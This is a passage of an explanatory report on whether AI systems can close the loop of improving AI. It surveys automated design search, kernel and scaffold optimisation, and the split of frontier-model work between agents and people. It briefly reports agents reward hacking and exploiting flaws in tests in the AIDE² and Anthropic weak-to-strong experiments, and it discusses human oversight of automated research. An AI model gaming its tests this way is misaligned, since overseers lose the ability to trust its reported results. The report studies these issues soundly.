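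Toner and colleagues describe four scenarios that participants in the 2025 Georgetown workshop had for what automation might do. In an "explosion", AI takes over a growing share of the work, and each gain speeds up the next until people have no part left. In a "fizzle", automation also spreads, but the research yields too little to sustain further gains, and capabilities level off. In the other two scenarios, people stay involved in the work.

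One of these uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about speeding up part of a process. If AI takes over a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If AI did 90% of the work instantly, overall progress would be only ten times faster, because people would still do the remaining 10% at their old speed. In the other picture, the "expanding pie", progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, so the human share does not shrink toward zero.

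Anthropic has already run into a small case of this. As its agents wrote more code, people could not review it fast enough, a delay Anthropic explains with Amdahl's law. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change. The episode fits both the bottleneck view, since automation created new work for people, and the sufficiency view, since AI soon began to take over that work.

### Whether people are needed or ought to be kept

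People who say that humans belong in the loop may be predicting that the work would fail without them, or recommending that people keep certain decisions even if software could make them. OpenAI does both. When it says that people judge which results to pursue, it is mostly describing work that agents do not yet do well enough. Leaving the deployment decision to people is a policy choice.

Much of what OpenAI and its leaders have said recently is about what AI companies should do. OpenAI writes that the benefits of automated research do not necessarily mean it should pursue rapid recursive self-improvement, and that it does not yet know how to get all the way there safely. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. *OpenAI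 wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, went further, calling for AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each step up.

This suggests, if anything, that OpenAI's leaders think people might stop being necessary, since there would be little point in restraining a loop that could not close. It is not evidence that people are necessary. Narayanan separates his prediction that a human bottleneck will remain from his view that the bottleneck is good, which he holds because it gives people enough points of contact with the process to stay in control. He would like regulators to target fully closed loops.

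A recommendation is also a poor guide to what companies will do. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push developers to automate as fast as they can, even if they dislike the consequences.

### The missing-ingredient view

Hector Zenil of King's College London and his co-authors Uthamacumaran and Ozelim give the most developed version of this view in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026). The paper considers a model trained only to imitate its predecessor's output. At best, the model becomes a perfect copy. If it differs, nothing in the training makes the difference an improvement. A loop therefore needs a standard for telling whether a successor is better or merely different.

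The standard also has to be independent of the system. If one family of models proposes the changes, sets the targets and scores the results, a rising score may only mean that the models agree with one another more. But an independent standard does not require people. A chess program that plays against itself generates all its own games, but the rules of chess still determine who won. A proof checker can reject a bad proof even if the model that wrote it assigned it high confidence. Zenil and colleagues say that such loops can improve with hardly any human-made material.

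They think the real difficulty is open-ended improvement. The rules of chess never change, but a system that keeps improving across many fields will outgrow its tests and need new ones. As the system takes over more of the testing, there is less to stop it from pursuing a bad measure or treating its answers as true because they are consistent with each other.

They think "symbolic model synthesis" is missing, by which they mean building explicit models, such as programs, equations or causal hypotheses, working out what follows from them, and testing the consequences. Statistical prediction alone does not do this, because different mechanisms can produce the same data. For example, if two changes to a training recipe have always been made together, past results cannot show which one helped, and someone has to think of an experiment that separates them.

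Zenil and colleagues now describe their thesis as "narrower than a universal impossibility theorem", so they do not claim to have proved that current systems cannot close the loop. They count any neural network that builds and tests explicit models as having the missing ingredient. They also say that Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra, two of the strongest current models, are no longer purely statistical, which makes them better candidates, though still limited ones. Their objection is strong against a bare model that learns only from its own output, but much weaker against an agent that trains small models and measures how they perform. Whether that agent can keep improving depends on how good its tests are and how independent they remain.

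Salvaggio's question about the "self" in self-improvement leads him to a similar worry. A fleet of agents usually consists of many copies of one model, so they may converge on the same ideas. He compares a fully enclosed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound breaks down into noise. To avoid this, a loop needs varied input and some signal that can stand in for human judgement.

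Where variety would come from depends on what counts as the "self". A bare model has to get it from outside, while a whole laboratory gets much of it from the people who work there. Salvaggio does not rule out automating this variety, but he thinks doing so is very different from setting a swarm of agents to work on tasks that a computer can grade.

The introspection argument of Zhang and his co-authors also belongs here. They argue that the missing ingredient is a system's access to itself. A training recipe can supply much of that access, so their objection, like Zenil's, applies most strongly to a model by itself.

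### The five points in dispute

Better data may not settle the whole dispute. Toner and colleagues found that people who expect rapid progress and people who expect a plateau can each explain away results that don't fit their view. For example, models in 2025 struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Those who expect a plateau could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expect rapid progress could blame the software that connected the models to the computer. A rising share of automated tasks is also open to two interpretations, since it may mean that the rest will follow or that the easy ones came first.

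Narrower predictions are harder to explain away, and the three views make different ones on five points.

| Point in dispute | Sufficiency view | Bottleneck view | Missing-ingredient view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding better designs | Agents find most improvements by trial and error, and good judgement follows | Agents improve single measures, while people choose directions and make the parts work together | Agents stall unless they can build and test explanations of why a design works |
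| Carrying out the remaining steps | The human share shrinks until nothing is left | Some steps resist automation, or new ones keep appearing | AI may be able to do all the labour, which was never the main obstacle |
| Verifying successors | Automated tests and reviewers become good enough | People must still judge which results to trust | Verification works only while the checks stay independent of the system |
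| Doing without outside input | Experiments inside a data centre supply most of what the loop needs | People remain an important source of direction and correction | A loop that learns only from its own output stagnates or gets worse |
| Compounding | Each generation speeds up work on the next | Progress continues at a pace that people and friction limit | Gains do not build on one another unless the tests improve too |

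Failure on any point except compounding would keep the loop open. Verification may leave the least room for error, because errors accumulate. Clark imagines a method for keeping models aligned that is 99.9% accurate in each generation. After 50 generations its accuracy would be about 95%, and after 500 only about 60%. This assumes that nobody corrects the errors along the way, but it explains why Clark, who expects the loop to close soon, also worries about checking the results. He says in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) that organisations still have to work out the tools for this checking.

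Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* defends the sufficiency view against the objection that a data centre provides too little outside input for AI systems to learn about the world. It argues that good learning methods tend to transfer. One algorithm mastered both chess and Go, and the transformer, which researchers developed for text, also works for images and sound. An AI system inside a data centre might therefore discover a method that learns real-world tasks from few examples. The system would still need some real tasks to test the method, and Forethought expects a shortage of data to slow progress even if it does not stop it.

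A closed loop would be recursive self-improvement only if its gains compounded. In the workshop's "fizzle", AI could take over all the work and still produce successors that were barely better. Coordination could also slow progress. The simplest models of an intelligence explosion assume that better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and that these researchers then find still better algorithms. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that a project also needs ways to use that many researchers at once. In the past, the number of researchers was usually the tighter limit, but if AI made researchers abundant, the limit might become how many of them can work on the same problem without waiting for one another's results.

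## Whether AI systems can find better designs for AI systems

On the sufficiency view, agents can find most improvements to AI by trial and error. Since 2025, several groups have built agents that do this, and Google now uses some of the results to train its Gemini models. But the groups have improved different things. Faster code makes the same model cheaper to train, and a better scaffold makes a better agent from the same model. Only a better training recipe or architecture produces a better model, and few people have tested the ones that AI has found on large models.

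### How the search works

Nearly all of these systems repeat one procedure:

1. A person supplies a working program, such as a script that trains a small model, and the system measures its score.
2. A language model reads the program and the earlier results, then proposes a change to the code.
3. The system runs the changed program within a fixed budget.
4. An evaluator scores the result.
5. If the score beats the best so far, the changed program replaces the old one. Otherwise the system discards it. Either way, the search returns to step 2.

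*The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which compares ten such methods, reduces the procedure to four lines of code. Some systems keep many programs instead of only the best one. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, maintains a population of programs and has a language model alter some of the better ones. A program with a mediocre score may contain an idea that a later version needs, so a search can get stuck if it discards that program at once.

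People make several decisions before the search starts. They choose the first program and the parts of it that the agent may edit, which define the search space. They set a budget of time or money for each trial, so that a candidate cannot win by using more computing power. They also decide how to score candidates, which can be the hardest part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics and found that these experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

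People may also step in during the search and do some of the design themselves. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a project in which agents wrote code for Nvidia chips while people set the objective and the rules for accepting a change. When progress stalled, people switched between GPT and Claude models, moved the search to a different part of the code, or had several agents debate.

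A fixed score eventually limits the search too. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that an agent's improvement slows or stops once it has learned everything a test can measure.

Researchers automated parts of AI design long before language models could write code. In hyperparameter tuning, a program tries different values for settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. In neural architecture search, a program tries different layouts for the network. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one network to propose layouts for others and rewarded it when the proposals performed well. Later methods used simulated evolution or selected components during training. In most of this work, people supplied the components and the rules for combining them, and the search could not go beyond these. A 2020 project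 called AutoML-Zero removed much of this restriction by building learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations. A later search over programs found Lion, a new rule for updating a network's weights.

Searching over programs used to be very inefficient because most random changes to code break it. A language model has learned from a lot of code and research, so the code it changes usually runs, and the changes often reflect a sensible idea. It can also rewrite any part of a program instead of choosing from a fixed list of changes. In principle, the search space now includes every program that a computer can run, though the search may never find the better ones.

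### Faster code for the same model

AI systems have had their clearest success with kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a chip. Kernels suit automated search because a computer can check whether a new version gives the same answers as the old one and measure how fast it runs.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) used two Gemini models, a fast one to propose many ideas and a stronger one to propose better ones. It found a way to split up large matrix multiplications that sped up an important kernel in Gemini by 23% and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. It also sped up FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for transformers, by up to 32.5%. Optimizing kernels this way took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of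 Google's worldwide computing resources.

Amdahl's law explains the difference between 23% and 1%. The two figures imply that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of Gemini's training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. Still, the gain held at the largest scale, because Google used the new kernel to train a frontier model. Gemini models also helped make Gemini training cheaper, which is a small example of AI systems improving their own development. The new kernel did not make Gemini more capable, but a company can spend the savings on more experiments or a larger model.

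AlphaEvolve has since become a regular tool at Google. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, reports that engineers use it to help design the next generation of Google's AI chips. In two days, the system also found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a task that had taken people months. Meta has a similar system in production. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports kernels 1.25 to 17 times faster than the ones they replaced, across Meta's language models and recommendation systems.

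The size of such a gain depends heavily on how good the original code was, as Anthropic's test of its own models shows. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

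Anthropic warns against reading 52 as a speed-up for real training, because the number depends on how much the starting code can be improved. Google's engineers had already optimised Gemini's training, and AlphaEvolve saved 1%. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models, perhaps because the original code was less optimised. Anthropic's test is therefore weak evidence of how much faster a frontier model could be trained. It is much better evidence that models have improved at this kind of work, since every model started from the same code, and that they can now do it far better than a skilled person working for a day.

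### Better scaffolds around the same model

Scaffolds are easy to change, so they are a convenient place to test whether an agent can improve itself. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent rewrites its own scaffold. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead.

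It began as a simple agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent studies the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new agent then takes a programming test. It joins the archive if it works and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

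Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that after 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on the experiment's version of SWE-bench, a test built from real problems in open-source software. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, a way to compare several solutions before choosing one, and a record of what they had already tried. The paper also reports that the best scaffold helped when the researchers replaced the model inside it, and that a scaffold developed on Python tasks worked better in other languages too.

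The model's weights stayed the same. Zhang, Hu and their co-authors suggest that such agents could one day rewrite the code that trains their models, but left this for future work because of the cost. The agents also could not change the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, which people had written. By mid-2026, newer models were solving nearly all of SWE-bench, so better models have raised the score more than this search over scaffolds did.

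The experiment offers some evidence that the improvement was recursive. Progress was much slower in a comparison run where the original agent wrote all the modifications, which suggests that the improved agents were better at making further improvements. The researchers assumed that an agent that programs better will also be better at modifying itself, but this is only partly right. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* found a mismatch between an agent's score on programming tests and its potential for self-improvement, and proposes judging an agent by how well its descendants perform.

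Weco AI, a company that builds research agents, tested the same idea on AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its system, AIDE², which has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve programs on a set of tasks, such as training a model to reach a high score. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's code and keeps the new version if it does better. The inner agent never sees the data that determine its final grade, and every version can spend the same amount of money on each task, so a higher grade should reflect a better research method rather than a bigger budget.

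AIDE² ran for eight days without human help, tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while the agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final version also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four other sets of tasks that weren't used to select the rewrites, including weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the original tasks.

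Most of the changes dealt with problems familiar to agent builders. The original agent kept refining its best solution even after progress had stopped, so the new version regularly tries another approach. The new version also reads a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full record, which made its prompts up to 50 times shorter and left more money for experiments. Another new rule was meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck, but it never changed the agent's choice when the researchers replayed the results.

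The new agents also did less reward hacking. To measure this, Srikanth and his co-authors had each agent speed up a kernel in isolation, then inserted the kernel into a real training program to see whether the gain survived. The rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the engineers' agent. The test covered only 38 cases, so the fall amounts to about nine fewer cases. The fall is encouraging because nobody had selected the agents for less reward hacking, but the researchers could not tell which changes were responsible.

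Weco calls this process recursive self-improvement, but the new agents never did the rewriting during the eight-day run. The engineers' agent ran the outer loop from start to finish, using a stronger model than the agents it was improving. Each accepted change gave the engineers' agent better code to start from but did not make it better at writing the next change.

The researchers therefore ran an "ignition test", which compared the best agent from the first half of the run with the engineers' agent at running the outer loop. Each agent ran the loop three times, for 50 steps each time. The average final grades were 0.780 for the new agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The new agent seemed to get near its final grade sooner, but the researchers consider the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs. A more reliable test would have cost too much. AIDE² shows that a search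 can produce a better research agent than two years of human work did, but it doesn't show that the better agent is also better at producing its successor.

Improvements to scaffolds seem to carry over well between models. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a system called LIFE-HARNESS, which developed a scaffold around a small model with 4 billion weights. That scaffold then helped 17 other models without any retraining, probably because many of an agent's failures come from badly formatted commands or an overfull memory, which affect large and small models alike.

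### Better training recipes

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a coding agent the training script for a small language model. His program, autoresearch, runs a very simple search for better designs. The agent changes the script, trains the model for five minutes, and measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen. If the prediction improves, the agent keeps the change. The agent can change the model's architecture and training method, but not the file that prepares the data.

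Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a model with twice as many layers. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* reports that the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by about 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Karpathy had already tuned the script by hand, so the agent found improvements that an expert had missed.

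Many of the changes were adjustments to settings. Garry's List reproduces the log of a run with 83 experiments, in which the agent kept 15 changes. For example, the agent halved the amount of data the model processed in each step and adjusted several learning rates. A few changes altered the architecture slightly, such as shortening the stretch of text that some layers could use. Autoresearch improved the training recipe, and the changes also improved a larger model, though that model was still tiny by current standards.

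Agents do less well across a wider range of training problems. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), each agent gets one of ten research codebases and four hours on a chip to improve its training algorithm. Agents succeeded only some of the time, and the result depended heavily on how much reasoning they were allowed. In another test, PostTrainBench, agents had to post-train a language model by themselves. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that they fell far short of human developers on average, but beat them on one task with an especially clear measure of success.

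Anthropic gave its agents more freedom in its April 2026 experiment on an open problem in AI safety, "weak-to-strong supervision". People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. To study this on a small scale, researchers use a weak model to label training data for a stronger one, then measure how much of the stronger model's ability the training brings out. They express the result as the share of the performance gap recovered:

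(*new method* − *weak model*) / (*best possible* − *weak model*)

Here, "best possible" is how well the strong model does after training on correct labels. A result of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the experiment, which used a weak model with half a billion weights and a strong one with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97% at a cost of about $18,000.

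This task was much more creative than adjusting a training script, and some of the agents' methods were probably unlike anything a person would have tried. But the comparison with the two researchers is less fair than it looks, because the agents worked far longer in total and could invent methods, while the researchers tuned known ones. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts for scoring, which makes it easier to find a method that happens to suit one test. Some agents exploited flaws in the tests, and the researchers had to disqualify those results.

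People also helped by giving each agent a different starting idea. Without this, the agents soon settled on similar methods, and their result was only about three times that of the researchers, instead of four times. This supports Salvaggio's worry that copies of one model will converge on the same ideas, but it also shows that a vague hint can do much to prevent it. A more detailed plan made the agents perform worse.

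Anthropic then tested whether the methods worked on other tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on programming. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made the programming results worse. The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using the company's own training system. This method had recovered 78% of the gap on the small models, but it improved Sonnet 4's score by only half a point, which could easily have been chance.

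The agents' ideas may still be useful for large models despite this one failed attempt. Wen and his co-authors tried only one idea and one way of measuring. The method relied on the strong model's own preferences between two answers, and they suspect they measured those preferences too crudely. But the agents' methods exploited particular features of the small models and their data, and those features were missing or hard to detect in the larger model.

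### New architectures

Agents have also designed new architectures, mostly alternatives to the attention mechanism in transformers. Attention lets a model relate each word to all the earlier ones, so computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention instead keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier words, so computation grows only in proportion to the length. Keeping the right information in that summary is difficult.

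In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a system called ASI-ARCH propose and test designs for linear attention. It ran 1,773 experiments and found 105 architectures that the team describes as state of the art. Their baseline was an existing design, DeltaNet. The best new architecture improved on it by nearly three times as much as Mamba2, a well-known human design, did.

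A later project tested whether an AI-found architecture still works in a larger model. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) organised agents into teams and gave them models with 150 million weights to experiment on. The teams' best design added a second, simpler memory to an existing architecture, Gated DeltaNet-2. The researchers then built a version with 1.3 billion weights, which beat Gated DeltaNet-2 in all three kinds of test (language modelling, common-sense reasoning and retrieving information from a text).

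Variety helped, as it did in Anthropic's experiment. When the researchers gave the agents in a team different scientific backgrounds, the team tried a wider range of ideas and found better architectures. When the agents tried to improve only language modelling, their designs did less consistently well on the other tests. This gives some support to Lambert's objection that agents are good at improving single numbers, but the researchers could reduce the problem by scoring several abilities at once.

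Designs found by AI can also be useful for more than one kind of data. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) ran 3,106 experiments on models of molecules and of language. All 41 design changes that the agent discovered worked for both.

No developer has publicly reported using an AI-found architecture in a frontier model. The nearest cases come from AlphaEvolve, which wrote kernels that sped up Gemini's training and redesigned a circuit for Google's AI chips. In its review of AlphaEvolve's first year, Google DeepMind also mentions progress on "neural network building blocks", but does not say whether Gemini uses any of them. Leading developers seldom publish details of their architectures, so one may already have adopted an AI-found design without announcing it.

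### From small models to frontier models

Almost all of these experiments used small models, because an agent can train hundreds of them. Human researchers also experiment on small models. Even so, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) points out that experiments now account for most of the cost of developing a model. Results from small models often don't hold for large ones. One reason is that small models are unusually hard to tune, so their performance depends too much on settings such as the learning rate. A new design may look better only because the settings happened to suit it.

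As a remedy, *Small-Scale Experiments* proposes exploring the settings thoroughly on small models, then using simple rules to adjust them for larger ones. Agents should be good at the exploration, which is repetitive, takes little compute and is easy to score. If the rules prove reliable, an agent could learn a lot about a large model without training one. But the approach applies to changes in the model, and improvements to the training data will probably need other methods.

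A gain found on a small model can also nearly disappear on a larger one for reasons unrelated to tuning. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that starting training from smaller random weights reduced the prediction error of a model with 100 million weights by about 0.05, but that of a model with 1.5 billion weights by only 0.003. An agent that tested the idea only on the small model would have greatly overestimated its benefit for larger models. It might have abandoned the idea if it had also tested the larger one.

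Both would have been wrong. The researchers found that two parts of the architecture were suppressing the effect in larger models, and when they changed those parts, the benefit returned. On the missing-ingredient view, this kind of work is essential, because the researchers had to explain a result and test the explanation. Nothing prevents an agent from doing it, and the agents in Anthropic's supervision experiment often removed parts of a method to see which ones mattered. But the simple search procedure does not require it. Autoresearch keeps any change that improves the score, so at the larger size it could have accepted the tiny gain without any test of why it had shrunk.

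*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) notes that a model's error in predicting text like its training data usually falls smoothly as models grow, so researchers can often forecast it from small runs. Performance on particular tasks is harder to forecast. Small experiments also cannot show whether their results will hold at larger scales, so someone has to run larger ones to check.

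This limits one of the best arguments for the sufficiency view. Anthropic suggests that agents may be able to make up for poor research judgement by testing a huge number of ideas. The supervision experiment and autoresearch both support this for small models. Karpathy's 700 experiments, at five minutes each, would have taken less than 60 hours of training. But a single frontier run occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks, so no company could test 700 ideas that way. At that scale, an agent would need either a reliable way to predict the result or the judgement to choose a few ideas worth the expense.

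Human researchers cannot test every idea at full scale either, so an agent would only have to be about as good as they are at choosing which ones to test. These experiments did not measure whether an agent could do this, because people made the choices. Karpathy decided to try his agent's changes on a larger model, Anthropic's researchers picked the method to test on Sonnet 4, and people chose which linear-attention design to scale up.

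## Which steps of building a frontier model people still carry out

In the experiments on better designs, people decided which ideas to test on a large model. The leading AI companies divide the rest of the work similarly. Agents write most of the code, run experiments and monitor training, while people decide what to build, which results to trust and whether to release the model. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' records of their own staff, and each company measures something different.

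OpenAI's September 2026 report on research acceleration has the broadest breakdown. It sorts the output of the company's coding agents into six phases of AI research defined by the research group Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing experiments and systems, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating. Output grew in every category between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and run monitoring grew noticeably after that. High-level planning stayed a tiny fraction of the total.

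OpenAI measured this output in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Counting tokens understates planning, because writing a program can take thousands of tokens and stating a decision only a few dozen. Still, an agent that ran a research programme would have to write plans, compare options and revise its plans, and OpenAI's agents do little of this.

The table goes through the stages in order. Its last column gives the main reason that people are still involved.

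| Stage | What AI does | What people do | Why people still do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Suggests ideas and next steps | Choose targets and decide which ideas get computing time | AI's judgement is weaker |
| Choosing data | Filters data and grades examples | Decide what the data should teach and which sources to use | Weaker judgement and legal responsibility |
| Writing code | Writes most of it | Set tasks, correct the course, approve changes | Partly ability, partly policy |
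| Launching and watching runs | Finds and repairs many faults | Commit the chips and handle what agents miss | Partly ability, partly policy |
| Post-training | Grades answers and runs experiments | Decide how the model should behave and secure the training environment | Partly ability, partly policy |
| Interpreting results | Reruns analyses and drafts conclusions | Decide which findings are real and important | AI's judgement is weaker |
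| Approving release | Helps to test the model | Decide whether staff or the public may use it | Policy |
| Serving the model | Fixes faults and speeds up code | Write or correct much of the serving code | AI often fails |
| Obtaining chips and power | Helps to design chips | Make, buy, install and power them | Physical work and legal authority |

### Setting goals and choosing data

Anthropic compares Claude's progress with an employee's career. A new employee gets a specified task, such as repairing a broken export button. A more experienced employee gets only a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and works out the method alone. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. In engineering, Claude has reached the middle level but not yet the senior one.

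The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers interviewed for the company's November study also criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", meaning large amounts of careless output. They credited people with the ideas that the study sampled from the development of GPT-6 Astra. For a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights about pretraining. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

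That difference between two closely related models is only a weak sign that agents have begun to influence the direction of research, because "helped" could mean many things. An agent could have helped by proposing a new way to train, or merely by running the experiment in which a person noticed something odd. Either way, the agent did not decide to commit a frontier training run to the idea.

The evidence on choosing data is less direct. Models already filter training data, but someone has to decide what the filter should keep, including how much code and which languages. Someone also has to judge which skills the last model lacked and whether the company may legally use a particular collection. An agent would have trouble learning to make these choices by trial and error, because their full effect appears only after training.

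### Writing code

AI has taken over most visibly in writing code. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the figure is based on the number of lines, not their quality. Many of its employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

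People can still direct the work when AI writes the code. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026, according to the news site Decrypt, that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. For example, an engineer may notice a problem, explain it and reject the first attempt before an agent writes every line of the final change.

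Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. By comparison, Claude writes more than four-fifths of the company's code. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises, and tasks that would take a person longer count for more. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings, which is a reason for caution about the exact number.

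Anthropic tracks the figure because it worries about a gradual handover. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the risk as a shift from AI that "collaborates" to AI that "leads" and makes consequential decisions, such as the direction of research. The figure rose from 1% to 26% in six months, but people still wrote the broad prompts for the tasks behind that rise. It might rise further by covering more such tasks, without Claude gaining any say over which prompts to write.

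AI is also taking over code review, though less completely. When Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. The reviewer can therefore catch bugs that engineers miss, but it would have missed about two-thirds of these.

### What agents finish without help

OpenAI's November 2026 study bears more directly on the question of closure because it estimates how often agents finish a task without human intervention. OpenAI grouped delegated tasks by how long it estimated each would take a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that on tasks of two to four hours, agents' estimated unaided success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

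Each rate nearly doubled or more than doubled in seven months, but OpenAI cautions that the tasks researchers choose to delegate may have changed too. If agents succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and researchers delegate equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 35%. If researchers then keep most of the hard tasks for themselves, so that 80% of the delegated tasks are easy, the rate rises to 50% even though the agents are no better. Researchers who trust their agents more may instead give them harder work, in which case the rate would understate the agents' improvement.

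Researchers' choices about what to delegate affect what the figures measure, as well as the trend. A success rate of 46% covers only work that a researcher thought worth delegating, which excludes most high-level planning, so it does not measure the share of AI research that agents could do. It also provides little evidence about work that takes weeks, because the longest tasks in these bands would take a single working day.

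The earlier OpenAI report shows that, over about six months up to July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. This figure covers only sessions in which an AI classifier could establish whether the agent had succeeded. An intervention might be a small correction, but each one counts under the strict definition of closure because the work might have failed without it.

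Anthropic reports a higher comparable figure, with Claude succeeding on 76% of the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic staff gave it in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic defines these tasks as problems with no clear specification, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. Another Claude model judged each session and counted it as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections.

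The figures don't show that Anthropic's agents are much better than OpenAI's, because the companies sorted their tasks differently and used different judges. Anthropic's figure can also shift when the workload changes. In addition, an open-ended task may be short. Finding the one setting that breaks a program is open-ended because nobody knows the answer in advance, but the engineer knows when the problem is gone. People choosing what the next model should be good at have no such clear sign that they have succeeded.

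OpenAI also asked 101 people how much they valued the agents. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents. This suggests that researchers see agents as a substitute for a good part of their team, but not all of it. The choice was hypothetical, so respondents may have been more willing to give up colleagues than they would be in practice.

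### Training runs, post-training and serving

Once the code is written, someone has to keep the training run going for weeks. OpenAI's agents do best at this kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, they succeeded unaided in an estimated 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs for problems, according to EconoTimes. Monitoring suits them because a run produces measurements constantly, and many faults have recognisable signs.

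A 79% success rate is still too low for a long run that no person is watching. If a run required ten such tasks and their outcomes were independent, an agent would complete all ten about 9% of the time. The odds are better in real runs, because an agent can try again and many failures do no damage. But a missed fault can waste days of work by thousands of chips, which is a good reason to keep an engineer on call.

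Agents also diagnose faults, sometimes much faster than people. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade once began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. Claude took about two hours to do work that Anthropic says would normally take two to three days. At OpenAI, attendance has fallen at several teams' office hours for researchers with technical problems, and one team has stopped holding them.

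In the Anthropic case, Claude did nearly everything after the engineer noticed the crashes and decided they mattered. Software could take over that first step fairly easily by alerting an agent whenever a job fails. Noticing a fault that doesn't cause a crash is harder to automate. If a model trains smoothly on incorrectly prepared data, no alert goes out, and somebody has to notice that the results look strange.

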